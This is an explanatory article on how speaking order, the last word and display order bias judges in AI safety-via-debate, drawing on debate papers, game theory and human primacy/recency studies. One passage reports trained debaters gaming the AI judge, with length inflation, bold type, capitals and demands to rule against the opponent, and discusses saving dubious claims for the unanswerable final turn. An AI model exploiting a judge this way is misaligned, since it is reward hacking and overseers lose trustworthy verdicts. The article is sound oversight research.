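# Turn Order, the Last Word and Forfeits in Judged AI Debate

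## How a judged AI debate runs and where order enters

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that human supervisors cannot settle on their own. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over the answer. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems whose work people can no longer check directly.

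Much of AI training relies on people saying whether an output is good. For some tasks, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour. For others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, a person cannot do the task but can recognise success. In harder cases, an answer's flaws are too subtle for the person to notice. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) give two examples in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*: confirming a solution in graduate-level physics takes expertise, and evaluating a literature review takes time that the supervisor may not have. One remedy is to let a second AI point out the flaws. The second AI may allege a flaw that isn't real, so the first needs a chance to answer and the second a chance to reply, and the exchange becomes a debate if it continues long enough. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of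 the paper, Amodei and Irving compare the judge to a jury listening to rival expert witnesses.

### The 2018 protocol

The simplest version has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive the question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
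5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The developers train a model to win this game by having it play both sides many times. When they later use the model, they can stop after step 2 and take the answer. The method depends on it being "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues state as a conjecture to test. If they are right, a debater trained to win should end up telling the truth.

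They also offer an argument from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, in which the formulas include turn order. They replace the judge with a fast algorithm H that outputs 1 if the first debater, Alice, has won. In a debate of two statements on a question q, Alice can force a win when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. In words, there is a statement x such that the judge sides with Alice whatever reply y the second debater, Bob, gives after seeing x. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for all". A judge who checks a single unopposed argument can settle the problems in the class NP, those with solutions that are quick to verify. If the number of statements grows polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play extends this to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which is believed to be much larger. The theorem does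 not show how a human reader or a small language model will weigh the last statement when the debaters are imperfect.

### One exchange, two turn orders

The paper's example is choosing where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. In the idealised version, the exchange continues until one debater no longer believes another statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The last word would matter little under that rule, because the debater who resigned has nothing left to add.

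Experiments with language models usually fix the length in advance instead. Arnesen and colleagues gave each debater two turns. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used three rounds by default, with one turn per side in each round. When the length is fixed, at least one statement always goes unanswered, even if a good answer existed.

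Kenton and colleagues distinguish two ways of taking turns. With sequential turns, the second speaker sees the first speaker's statement from the same round before replying. With simultaneous turns, both debaters see only the earlier rounds before writing.

Suppose the holiday debate lasts two rounds. With sequential turns, it runs as above and ends with Bob's remark about expedited service. If the flight leaves in ten days, that remark is useless to the traveller, but Alice has no turn left to mention the date.

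Under simultaneous turns, the debaters write "Alaska" and "Bali" without seeing each other's answer. Both then read the two answers, so Alice can still raise the passport objection. Bob is writing at the same time and doesn't know that objection is coming, so he might write that Alaska is cold in February. The judge then has two objections and no reply to either. In a third round, Bob could bring up expedited service and Alice could defend the Alaskan winter, but those two statements would then go unanswered. Whichever round is last, each side makes a statement that the other cannot answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose this format in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* because earlier evidence suggested that sequential turns can tilt the judge towards the second speaker.

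### Four influences under one name

Talk of "going second" or "speaking last" tends to run together several influences that an experiment can, at least in principle, vary separately.

In a sequential debate, Bob sees Alice's statement before writing his own, which gives him an information advantage in every round. He can attack the weakest step in what Alice wrote, while she has to guard against everything he might say. Bob would keep this advantage even if Alice had one more turn at the end. Debaters may differ in how well they use it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash was relatively stronger in sequential debates and GPT-4o in simultaneous ones.

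A debater has the last word when no one can reply before the verdict. That debater can misquote the opponent or introduce a new claim without being corrected. Kenton and colleagues suggested that Bob might gain from sequential turns for this reason, since he can rebut Alice's final argument and she cannot rebut his. Game theory gives reasons why having the last word can help even when the judge is perfectly rational.

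Display order is the order in which the arguments appear on the page. Even statements written simultaneously must appear one above the other, and a judge may favour the upper or the lower one. Kenton and colleagues always printed Alice's argument before Bob's. Arnesen and colleagues put the debaters in random order, and Carro and colleagues also swapped the positions of the two arguments in each round. Swapping is harmless when neither argument replies to the other, but in a sequential debate it would put Bob's reply above the statement it answers. This makes speaking order and reading order hard to separate in sequential debates.

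Debates also differ in their number of turns. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems under two designs. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) In the design they call AB, Alice writes a solution and Bob criticises it. ABA adds a rebuttal from Alice. The extra turn gives Alice more room to argue, lets her read the critique before finishing, and gives her the last word instead of Bob. If ABA and AB give different results, we cannot tell from the comparison alone which of these changes was responsible.

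| Design | Who sees the other's statement of the same round | Whose final statement goes unanswered | Who comes first on the page | Number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential rounds | Second speaker | Second speaker's | First speaker | Equal |
| Simultaneous rounds | Neither | Both | Whoever the experimenter puts there | Equal |
| Solution and critique (AB) | Critic | Critic's | Solver | One each |
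| Solution, critique, rebuttal (ABA) | Critic; the solver then sees the critique | Solver's | Solver | Two for the solver, one for the critic |

### Judge accuracy and win rate by position

Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. Win rate by position is the share of debates that the first or second speaker wins, regardless of which side is right. Experimenters report accuracy far more readily, but accuracy alone can hide a large order effect.

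Suppose the truthful side speaks first in half of the debates and second in the other half. A judge who is right 85% of the time when the truthful side speaks second and 55% of the time when it speaks first has an accuracy of (85 + 55) / 2 = 70%. The second speaker wins 85% of the debates in which it is truthful and 45% of those in which it is not, or (85 + 45) / 2 = 65% overall. An unbiased judge who is right 70% of the time in either order has the same accuracy, but the second speaker then wins only (70 + 30) / 2 = 50% of the debates.

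More generally, let a₁ be the accuracy when the truthful side speaks first and a₂ the accuracy when it speaks second. Overall accuracy is (a₁ + a₂) / 2, and the second speaker's win rate is 1/2 + (a₂ − a₁) / 2. Because accuracy depends on the sum of a₁ and a₂ while the win rate depends on their difference, the second speaker could win anywhere from 20% to 80% of debates when accuracy is 70%.

The 2018 paper reports a mild order effect. Irving and colleagues had two programs take turns revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, which acted as judge. One program was honest and the other tried to make the classifier guess wrong. With four pixels and a liar that could change which digit it argued for, the honest side won 51.0% of games when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second. The average, 59.7%, doesn't show that gap. By the formula above, the second mover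 won about 59% of games. When the liar had to commit to a digit in advance, the honest side won 83.8% of games moving first and 86.7% moving second, so most of the order effect disappeared, along with most of the liar's wins.

Human judges can lean the other way, toward the first speaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people each to judge one AI-written debate about a detective story. The judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If the two orders are weighted equally, they were right 52% of the time, close to chance, and chose the first speaker 61% of the time. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only four stories, and the speaking order never changed within a story. The two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may just have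 been easier.

Similar average accuracy does not show that turn order is unimportant. Kenton and colleagues compared sequential with simultaneous turns in 2024, found no significant difference in judge accuracy, and concluded that the asymmetry between the speakers seemed unimportant. But if the truthful side is equally likely to speak first or second, an advantage for the second speaker raises accuracy in half of the sequential debates and lowers it in the rest, so the effects can cancel out. For example, judges could be right in 85% of sequential debates when the truthful side speaks second and 55% when it speaks first, which averages to the same 70% they might reach with simultaneous turns.

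### When the verdict is a training reward

An unnoticed order effect in a debate can produce wrong answers and a misleading evaluation. In training, it can also change how the debaters behave, because their rewards depend on the verdict. In their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues sampled the judge eight times per debate. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25, before any penalties for length or format. The training algorithm then made whatever behavior had earned reward more likely.

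If a judge's bonus for one seat stayed constant and debaters could not enlarge it, training would still push them towards the truth. Under the 85/55 judge, a debater in the first seat wins 55% of the time with the truth and 15% with a falsehood. In the second seat, those rates are 85% and 45%. Arguing for the truth raises the win rate by 40 percentage points in either seat, the same as under the unbiased judge, where the truth wins 70% of the time and a falsehood 30%.

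Debaters can learn to enlarge an order effect. A judge's random errors tend to average out over many debates, but debaters can exploit a systematic error, for instance by saving a dubious claim for the turn that nobody can answer. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues saw Bob's critiques grow much longer until Bob won on almost all prompts. They attributed this to the judge's bias toward long text, so it is not good evidence of an order effect. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a plainer account of the same project, Brown-Cohen and Kenton do see a clear advantage for Bob in reading Alice's solution before writing. Whatever the cause, when the debater in one seat wins nearly every debate, being truthful can do little to improve a debater's chances. If the truthful side is equally often in each seat and the second speaker wins 95% of debates, judge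 accuracy is at most 55%, and being truthful raises a debater's win rate by at most 10 percentage points.

Order can also change which mistakes the judge makes. When the solver always speaks first, the 85/55 judge rejects 45% of correct solutions and accepts 15% of wrong ones. If the judge leaned the other way, it would reject 15% of correct solutions and accept 45% of wrong ones. If half the solutions are correct, accuracy is 70% in both cases. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, argue that accepting a wrong solution is worse in training because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

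On that view, a bias towards the critic is the less serious fault. Brown-Cohen and Kenton are fairly unconcerned about it, because developers keep only Alice's first response and the bias means that response has to be very convincing. They are less happy with the tactics Bob used to win, which included bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge rule against Alice.

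## Why speaking last can help even before a perfectly rational judge

The last speaker can gain even when the judge understands every statement, forgets nothing and gets the probabilities right, whereas bold type and capital letters can only sway a judge who has weaknesses. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) showed this advantage of speaking last with a deliberately simple model they call feature debate.

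### The rules of feature debate

The model is based on the 2018 experiment in which two programs revealed pixels of a handwritten digit. A world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The answer to a question is the value of some function f of those features, also between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes and 0 means no. The debaters know every feature, but before the debate begins the judge knows only how probable each possible world is.

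1. Both debaters name an answer at the same time. Call the answers a₁ and a₂.
2. A random draw decides who speaks first.
3. The debaters take turns until each has spoken N times. Each statement gives the true value of one feature, and nobody may repeat a feature.
4. The judge, having heard 2N facts, works out the expected value of f given those facts. This is the judge's final belief.
5. Each debater's payoff is the distance from the opponent's answer to the final belief, minus the distance from its own answer.

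Suppose the answers are 0.2 and 0.8 and the final belief is 0.9. The debater who said 0.8 receives 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and the other receives −0.6. Once both have answered, the debater with the higher answer wants the final belief to be as high as possible, and the other wants it as low as possible.

### Why it helps to choose second

Take a debate with one statement each. The debater pushing the belief up chooses fact x, the debater pushing it down chooses fact y, and φ(x, y) is the belief that results. If the upward pusher speaks first, the other will pick the most damaging reply, so the result is the best of the worst cases, max_x min_y φ(x, y). If the upward pusher speaks second, the result is min_y max_x φ(x, y). For any φ,

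max_x min_y φ(x, y) ≤ min_y max_x φ(x, y).

To see why, let x* be the upward pusher's best opening and y* the downward pusher's. The downward pusher can reply to x* with y*, so the left side is at most φ(x*, y*). The upward pusher can reply to y* with x*, so the right side is at least φ(x*, y*). Repeating the argument for each pair of statements extends it to N rounds.

Let L be the final belief when the downward pusher speaks last, and U the final belief when the upward pusher does. The inequality means that L ≤ U. Kovařík and Carey state in Lemma 8 that, when the speaking order is random, the optimal answers are exactly those between L and U. The worst error under optimal play is then the distance from the true answer to L or to U, whichever is larger.

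Their Corollary 11 shows that if both answers lie between L and U, the last speaker gains |a₁ − a₂|, so the advantage grows with the debaters' disagreement. Suppose Bob speaks last and has given the higher answer. He drives the judge's belief to U, which is at least as high as both answers, so Alice's answer is farther from U than his by |a₁ − a₂|. If his answer is the lower one, he drives the belief to L and gains the same amount.

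### A worked example

Let the question be whether exactly one of two features equals 1. The judge believes that each feature has a 0.1 chance of being 1, independently of the other, and that otherwise it is 0. In fact both are 1, so the true answer is no, or 0. The judge's belief depends on what the debaters have revealed:

| What the judge has heard | Belief that the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
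| One feature, which is 1 | 0.9 |
| Both features, which are both 1 | 0 |

Alice speaks first and Bob speaks last, with one turn each (N = 1). A debater may reveal a feature of the world that is irrelevant to the question instead of a relevant one.

Suppose Alice speaks first and wants a high answer, while Bob wants a low one. If Alice reveals one of the two relevant features, Bob reveals the other and the judge's belief falls to 0. If she mentions something irrelevant, Bob also mentions something irrelevant and the belief stays at 0.18. Alice therefore chooses the irrelevant fact, and L = 0.18.

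Now suppose Bob wants a high answer. If Alice reveals a relevant feature, he says something irrelevant. If she doesn't, he reveals one himself. Either way the judge has heard exactly one of the two features, and U = 0.9.

If the judge sides with the likelier answer, Bob wins in both cases. The last speaker wins every debate in this world, so the judge is right 50% of the time if the truthful side speaks last in half the debates. Being honest doesn't help a debater either. If one debater answers 0, which is true, and the other answers 0.18, the truthful debater loses 0.18 whichever of them speaks last.

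With more features, the judge can swing back and forth. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of three features equal 1, each feature again has a prior chance of 0.1 of being 1, and all three are in fact 1. The judge initially gives "yes" a probability of 0.24. This rises to 0.82 after the judge hears one feature, falls to 0.10 after two, and reaches 1 after all three, because at each step the judge expects no more 1s and is surprised by the next. Kovařík and Carey compare this to a debate in which the judge always sides with whoever spoke most recently. In the extreme case, L is 0 and U is 1.

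These examples use unlikely worlds. In the two-feature example, the judge believes there is only a 1% chance that both features are 1. In the other 99% of cases, speaking order makes no difference under optimal play. The judge ends at 0.1 when both features are 0 and at 0.9 when exactly one is 1, close to the truth each time. A judge with accurate prior beliefs would therefore rarely face the problem. But it could come up constantly if the judge wrongly thinks that 1s are rare, and Kovařík and Carey warn that such behaviour might become the norm with a biased judge.

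### When order stops mattering

Bob has an advantage in the example because the two facts interact. Learning only that the second feature is 1 raises the judge's belief from 0.18 to 0.9. But if the judge has already heard about the first feature, the same fact lowers the belief from 0.9 to 0. Bob gains by waiting because he can see which effect his fact will have.

Kovařík and Carey prove that the advantage vanishes when the arguments are independent evidence. This means that, for someone who already knew the true answer, learning one fact would say nothing about the others. Each fact then multiplies the odds of a yes by a fixed number, whatever the judge has heard before. On a logarithmic scale the facts simply add up:

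final log-odds = prior log-odds + the sum of the strengths of the facts revealed.

Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1. Alice's best fact multiplies them by 4, and Bob's best fact divides them by 3. With one turn each, the odds end at 4 to 3, a probability of about 57%, whoever goes first. Neither debater gains from hearing the other first, because each one's best fact is the same whatever the other says. L and U are equal, and there is only one optimal answer.

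Kovařík and Carey consider independence a reasonable approximation when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car, and an especially good one for questionnaire results from unrelated people. It is a poor approximation for rebuttals. In the holiday debate, for example, pointing out that expedited passport service takes two weeks helps the case for Bali only if someone has raised the passport problem.

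The judge can still be wrong when order has no effect. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, the yes side has ten facts that each double the odds of yes, and the no side has one fact that divides them by 8. If each side presents one fact, the odds end at 1 to 4, or 20%, in either order. All eleven facts together would give odds of 128 to 1 in favour of yes.

### Reversing the order as a test

Kovařík and Carey propose using the order effect as a warning sign. If reversing the speaking order substantially changes the debaters' payoffs, the debate is probably bad at finding the truth. Reversal can move the final belief from L to U, and if these are far apart, no true answer can be close to both. The worst-case error is therefore at least half the gap, (U − L)/2. In the worked example, the gap is 0.72, so the worst-case error must be at least 0.36; it is actually 0.9.

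A small gap proves much less, because the result can be equally wrong in either order. Suppose the prior probability in the two-feature example is 0.5 instead of 0.1, with everything else unchanged. The judge then stays at 0.5 until both features are revealed, which the debater arguing for yes can always prevent. The result is 0.5 in either order, so the gap is zero even though the true answer is 0.

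Testing for the advantage of speaking last requires a new debate in which the other side speaks first. Swapping the order of the existing statements would not reveal it, because the judge in feature debate has no position bias and reaches the same belief from the same facts in any order.

Kovařík and Carey don't worry much about the unfairness itself, since a designer can remove it by randomising the order or having both sides speak at once. But the judge can still be wrong in a fair contest. If the two debaters in the worked example chose their facts simultaneously and randomised optimally, the judge's belief would average about 0.62, even though the truth is 0.

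### How much depends on the assumptions

Debaters in the model never lie. Kovařík and Carey justify this by supposing that the opponent can point out a lie, and that the judge can then check the relevant feature and punish the liar. That reasoning is weakest for the final statement, because the opponent has no chance to respond to it. Allowing lies would probably make the last word more valuable, unless the judge routinely checked the last claim.

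The judge is also not perfectly rational in one respect. It updates on each fact without asking why a debater chose to reveal that fact and not another, which is correct only if the facts are revealed as if at random. In the worked example, suppose Alice wants a low answer and opens by revealing that one feature is 1. If the other feature were 0, Bob could show it and prove that the answer is yes. If he talks about something irrelevant instead, a judge that asked why could infer that the other feature is also 1 and reach the right answer.

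Many people don't make that kind of inference. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants to estimate the average of six random numbers, each drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding others if needed to show at least three. Participants knew this rule. Someone who saw 130, guessed above, and was then shown 110, 130 and 150 should have estimated 110, because the two missing numbers had to be below 100 and would average about 70. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130.

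A control group received the same information with stand-ins for the missing numbers on the screen, and the two groups' estimates differed considerably. Of the participants who followed a stable, identifiable rule, 87% either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely. Reminding participants to think about the unseen numbers cut the neglect by about half. The experiment had no opponent, so it doesn't measure how people judge debates, but it suggests that many readers behave roughly like the judge in feature debate.

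Newer theory still relies on the same kind of judge. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) assumes that the judge neglects selection and that the evidence is independent, so the order of arguments doesn't affect the result. The order of answers still does, because each AI system sees the earlier answers before giving its own. Suppose there are two possible answers, the truth is slightly easier to support, and the systems slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. Two systems will both tell the truth, because if the first gave the wrong answer, the second could give the right one and win alone. Three systems will all give the wrong answer. If instead the truth is slightly harder to support and the systems slightly prefer the judge to be right, two systems will both answer wrongly and three will all answer correctly.

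*The Order of Presentation in Trials* (D'Agostino and Seidmann, 2021) finds that speaking last can help even when the judge knows that each side chooses its evidence strategically. In its model of a trial, both sides can call the same witnesses, and witnesses cannot lie. Neither side can prefer to go first, and in some cases both prefer to go second. These preferences are based on comparing the sets of equilibria (stable combinations of strategies and beliefs) possible under each order. With either order, there is always an equilibrium in which the judge reaches the verdict that the full evidence supports. Going second helps only by making additional equilibria possible.

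In one example, an innocent defendant sometimes has only witness 1 available and sometimes has witnesses 1 and 2. When the defendant is guilty, both are available, along with witness 3, who proves guilt. If the prosecution goes second, it can be stable for a guilty defendant to call only witness 1 and for the prosecution to add nothing, although it could call witness 3. The judge then cannot tell this case from that of the innocent defendant who has only witness 1, and convicts both. If the prosecution goes first, this outcome is no longer stable, partly because the defence can respond by calling witness 2, which shows that witness 1 was not the only one available. The side that speaks last has the last chance to affect which situations look alike to the judge. When the two sides don't have the same witnesses, speaking last may not help, and a litigant may prefer to go first.

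What the last speaker can do also matters. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2024), in *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates*, compare a second speaker who can only add information with one who can only blur what the first speaker revealed. When the speakers have opposed interests and the audience is rational, the audience learns the whole truth in the first case and nothing in the second. If speakers can only add information, either side can reveal everything, so each can guarantee itself at least the payoff from full disclosure. Either side can instead destroy all the information if they can only blur it. Feature debate lies between these extremes, because a debater can only add facts but may not have enough turns to reveal all the relevant ones.

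Finally, the proofs assume optimal play. A debater who cannot find the best reply may gain little from the last turn, and Kovařík and Carey expect stronger debaters to sometimes win from the worse position. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how large the advantage is for real language models.

### Choosing a rule that makes the reply informative

Kovařík and Carey take the judge's reasoning as given and work out what the debaters will do. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) instead let the listener choose the procedure and the rule for picking a winner before the debate starts. They ask which choice leads to the fewest wrong verdicts when there is time for only two arguments.

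In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, a question has five aspects, each supporting either debater 1 or debater 2. The debater with at least three aspects in their favor should win. Both debaters know all five aspects, but each can point only to aspects that support their own side. Glazer and Rubinstein count how many of the 2⁵ = 32 possible cases even the best rule gets wrong, with a 50% chance of error counting as half a mistake.

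| Procedure | Fewest possible mistakes in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| One debater makes two arguments | 4 |
| Both debaters make one argument simultaneously | 5 |
| One debater makes an argument, then the other replies | 3 |

If all cases are equally likely, the error rates are 12.5%, 15.6% and 9.4%.

With one speaker, the obvious rule of accepting any two supporting aspects gives the wrong verdict in all ten cases where the speaker has exactly two. A better rule divides the aspects into the groups {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} and requires two from the same group. A speaker with three or more aspects can always meet this requirement, but a speaker with exactly two can meet it in only four of those ten cases.

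The sequential procedure does better because the listener can make the required reply depend on the opening argument. One optimal rule is as follows:

| Debater 1 opens with aspect | Debater 2 wins only by replying with aspect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

If debater 1 opens with aspect 3 and debater 2 replies with anything but 4, the listener can conclude that aspect 4 also supports debater 1. If debater 1 opens with aspect 2 and debater 2 replies with neither 3 nor 5, the listener can conclude that aspects 2, 3 and 5 all support debater 1, after hearing only two arguments. A listener who only counted arguments would usually hear one from each side and have no reason to prefer either. The listener can't draw these inferences when the debaters argue simultaneously, because neither debater knows which argument needs an answer.

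The rule treats equally informative arguments unequally. Aspects 1 and 3 do not answer each other, so whichever is raised first wins. The rule also prevents the last speaker from dominating. Debater 1, who speaks first, wrongly wins two cases and wrongly loses one, for a total of 17 wins in 32 cases. When only particular replies count, the last speaker has the chance to answer but must find a reply that qualifies.

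Glazer and Rubinstein suspected that people already reason somewhat like this. They asked students in Tel Aviv to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, after an opponent showed that it had got worse in Bangkok. Half of 38 students chose Manila as the best counterexample, over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels. Geography had no bearing on the claim, but replying with a distant city may look like an admission that nearby cities support the opponent. The students only said which reply they would choose, so the survey doesn't show that listeners find those replies more convincing.

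The advantage of the sequential procedure is fragile because it depends on a rule that would be hard to state in ordinary language. If the listener can only require the debaters to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with another of its kind, the sequential procedure leads to seven mistakes. Requiring a single speaker to present two cities from the same group leads to only four. The advantage also depends on how many arguments the speakers can make. Li and Norman, in *Sequential persuasion*, study speakers who are free to choose how much information to reveal, and find that speaking in sequence can never be more informative than speaking simultaneously.

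Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a way to eliminate the mistakes by letting debaters do more than point to single facts. Debater 1 names three aspects as favourable, and debater 2 wins by showing that one of them is not. If at least three aspects are favourable, debater 1 can name three that debater 2 cannot refute. If fewer are, at least one of the named aspects must be unfavourable, and debater 2 can show this. Speaking last therefore helps debater 2 only against a false claim.

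*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) develops this idea of making claims and challenging their parts. It presents a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is a debater's best choice whatever the other debater does. An earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, guaranteed only that Bob had some winning strategy against each of Alice's dishonest strategies, and that strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways. In the new protocol, whenever Alice's claim is wrong, Bob can efficiently find a flawed sub-claim to show the human judge.

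## Primacy and recency in human judgement, and the evidence from surveys

The judge in feature debate reaches the same belief from the same facts in any order, but people often don't, even when nobody is trying to persuade them. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (Trueblood and Busemeyer, 2012) describes an experiment in which Bergus and colleagues (1998) asked 315 physicians to estimate the chance that a woman had an infection. Knowing only her complaint, the physicians put the chance at 0.67. One group then read her history and physical exam findings and raised its estimate to 0.78, then lowered it to 0.51 after reading the laboratory results. The other group read the laboratory results first and lowered its estimate to 0.44, then raised it to 0.59 after reading the history and exam findings. Both groups had read the same information, so under Bayes' rule their final estimates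 should have been the same.

The physicians showed a recency effect, because each piece of evidence moved them more when it came last. The opposite is a primacy effect. In a well-known example described in *Learning about causal relations that change over time* (2025), people think better of a stranger when they hear the good traits before the bad ones.

Psychologists have long found both primacy and recency effects, without settling which to expect. Carl Hovland's group at Yale collected experiments on persuasion in a 1957 book. Smith's encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects* summarises the results: the first message had the advantage in many studies, the last in others, and neither in others.

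### What could favour the first case or the last

Memory explains order effects less well than it seems to when there are only two cases. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) notes that people recall the beginning and end of a series better than the middle, but with two cases, each is at an end. Smith adds that how much people remember of a message poorly predicts how far it persuades them.

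Another possible explanation is early framing. The first case shapes how people understand the second, which then has to change an existing opinion rather than form a new one. Anchoring is the numerical version, in which people start from an early estimate and adjust it too little. A provisional verdict can have the same influence, and *Evaluating the validity of testimony* cites an experiment in which mock jurors' tentative verdicts affected their final ones. People also reassess the evidence to fit their verdict. *The cost of asking* (White, Pothos and Jarrett, 2020) reviews several such findings, including a study by Holyoak and Simon in which participants' ratings of the arguments in a complicated legal case shifted to match their decision.

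Fading attention also favours whoever goes first, because a tired reader gives later material less thought or compares it only with what is already in mind.

The fourth mechanism is story building. In Pennington and Hastie's story model, jurors fit the evidence into a causal account and then choose the verdict that matches it. If they wait until the end to do this, the order of the two sides should matter little, but how each side arranges its evidence can still matter. Pennington and Hastie found that evidence affected jurors differently when it followed the order of events than when it was sorted by issue. An opening speech can follow the order of events, while a rebuttal usually has to go issue by issue. This mechanism might therefore help the first speaker in a debate, though none of these studies tested that.

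Smith reports that Duane Wegener and colleagues found primacy effects when people were willing and able to think about a message, and recency effects when they weren't. Philip Tetlock found that both effects shrink when people feel responsible for the decision.

### Delays between the cases and before the verdict

Norman Miller and Donald Campbell (1959) showed that timing alone can reverse the effect. They gave students an abridged transcript of a real civil trial, rearranged into one block for the plaintiff and one for the defendant. Students received the second block either immediately after the first or a week later, then gave their opinion either at once or after a further week.

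| Gap between the two cases | Gap before the judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | No clear effect |
| None | One week | Primacy |
| One week | None | Recency |
| One week | One week | No clear effect |

Miller and Campbell reasoned from the fact that people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. When students judged right after the second case and had heard the first a week earlier, the second was fresh and the first had mostly faded. When they heard both in one sitting and judged a week later, both had faded about equally, and any advantage of coming first could show. The explanation is incomplete, because the students' actual recall didn't account for their opinions.

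A judge who reads a whole AI debate and decides immediately fits the top row of the table, where timing favours neither side. That would change if the judge read the opening statements on one day and the closing statements on another.

### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn tried to bring the conflicting results under one formula in 1992. In their belief-adjustment model, a person holds a belief between 0 and 1 and adjusts it as each item arrives. As White and colleagues set it out, the belief after item k is

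S_k = S_{k−1} + w_k [s(x_k) − R].

Here S_{k−1} is the belief before the item, s(x_k) is the person's own rating of the item, R is the reference point for that rating, and w_k is the weight the item receives. The model has two forms. When people weigh evidence for and against a claim, R is 0 and ratings run from −1 (wholly against) to +1 (wholly in favour). This is the adding form. The weights then depend on the current belief:

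- for an item against the claim, w_k = α S_{k−1};
- for an item in favour, w_k = β (1 − S_{k−1}).

The constants α and β, each between 0 and 1, measure how sensitive the person is to negative and positive evidence, respectively. Negative evidence lowers a strong belief the most, and positive evidence raises a weak one the most. Psychologists call this a contrast effect.

Suppose a judge starts at 0.5, both sensitivities are 0.5, and the judge considers one item wholly in favour and one wholly against. The item in favour moves the judge's current belief halfway to 1, and the item against moves it halfway to 0.

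| Order | Start | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, then con | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Con, then pro | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

If the judge in the table sides with the answer it finds more likely, whoever speaks last wins. A judge following Bayes' rule would end at 0.5 in both orders, because an argument that moves belief from 0.5 to 0.75 triples the odds, and an equally strong argument on the other side divides them by three. The judge in the table overshoots because the con argument lowers a belief of 0.75 by 0.375 but a belief of 0.5 by only 0.25.

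The size of the gap follows from a little algebra. Pro-then-con ends at (1 − α)[S₀ + β(1 − S₀)], and con-then-pro ends at (1 − α)S₀ + β[1 − (1 − α)S₀]. Subtracting the first from the second leaves

gap = αβ.

The starting belief cancels out, so the gap is the same whether the judge begins with a firm opinion or undecided. With a firm opinion, though, the two final beliefs are less likely to fall on opposite sides of 0.5 and change the verdict. For weaker items, each sensitivity shrinks in proportion to the item's strength. Two opposing arguments that each move the belief a fifth of the way to its side's end of the scale produce a gap of only 0.04, so recency should be strongest when both sides argue well.

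Two items on the same side produce no gap. If one closes half of the distance to 1 and the other a fifth, a belief of 0.5 ends at 0.8 in either order. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, give the model's main predictions as strong recency for mixed evidence and no order effect for consistent evidence. Another early test, *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993), found recency when the items conflicted, and more recency when their values were further apart. Training the participants did not remove it.

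The physicians' estimates also fit the formula fairly well. Under the model, each kind of evidence should have the same proportional effect whether it comes first or last. The laboratory results lowered the estimates by 34% when they came first (0.67 to 0.44) and by 35% when they came last (0.78 to 0.51). The history and exam closed 33% of the distance to certainty when they came first but 27% when they came last. From these figures, the model predicts a final gap of about 0.10 between the two orders, and the actual gap was 0.08.

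The other form of the model is for estimates on a one-way scale, such as how likeable someone is. R is then the current belief, and each item moves the belief towards the item's own value. In this averaging form, a favourable item lowers the belief if its value is below the current belief, so a debater who fills the last turn with weak leftover points can lower the judge's belief. If the belief is 0.8 and the next item is worth 0.6, then with α = 0.5 the new belief is 0.8 + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.8) = 0.72.

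### Judging at each step or once at the end

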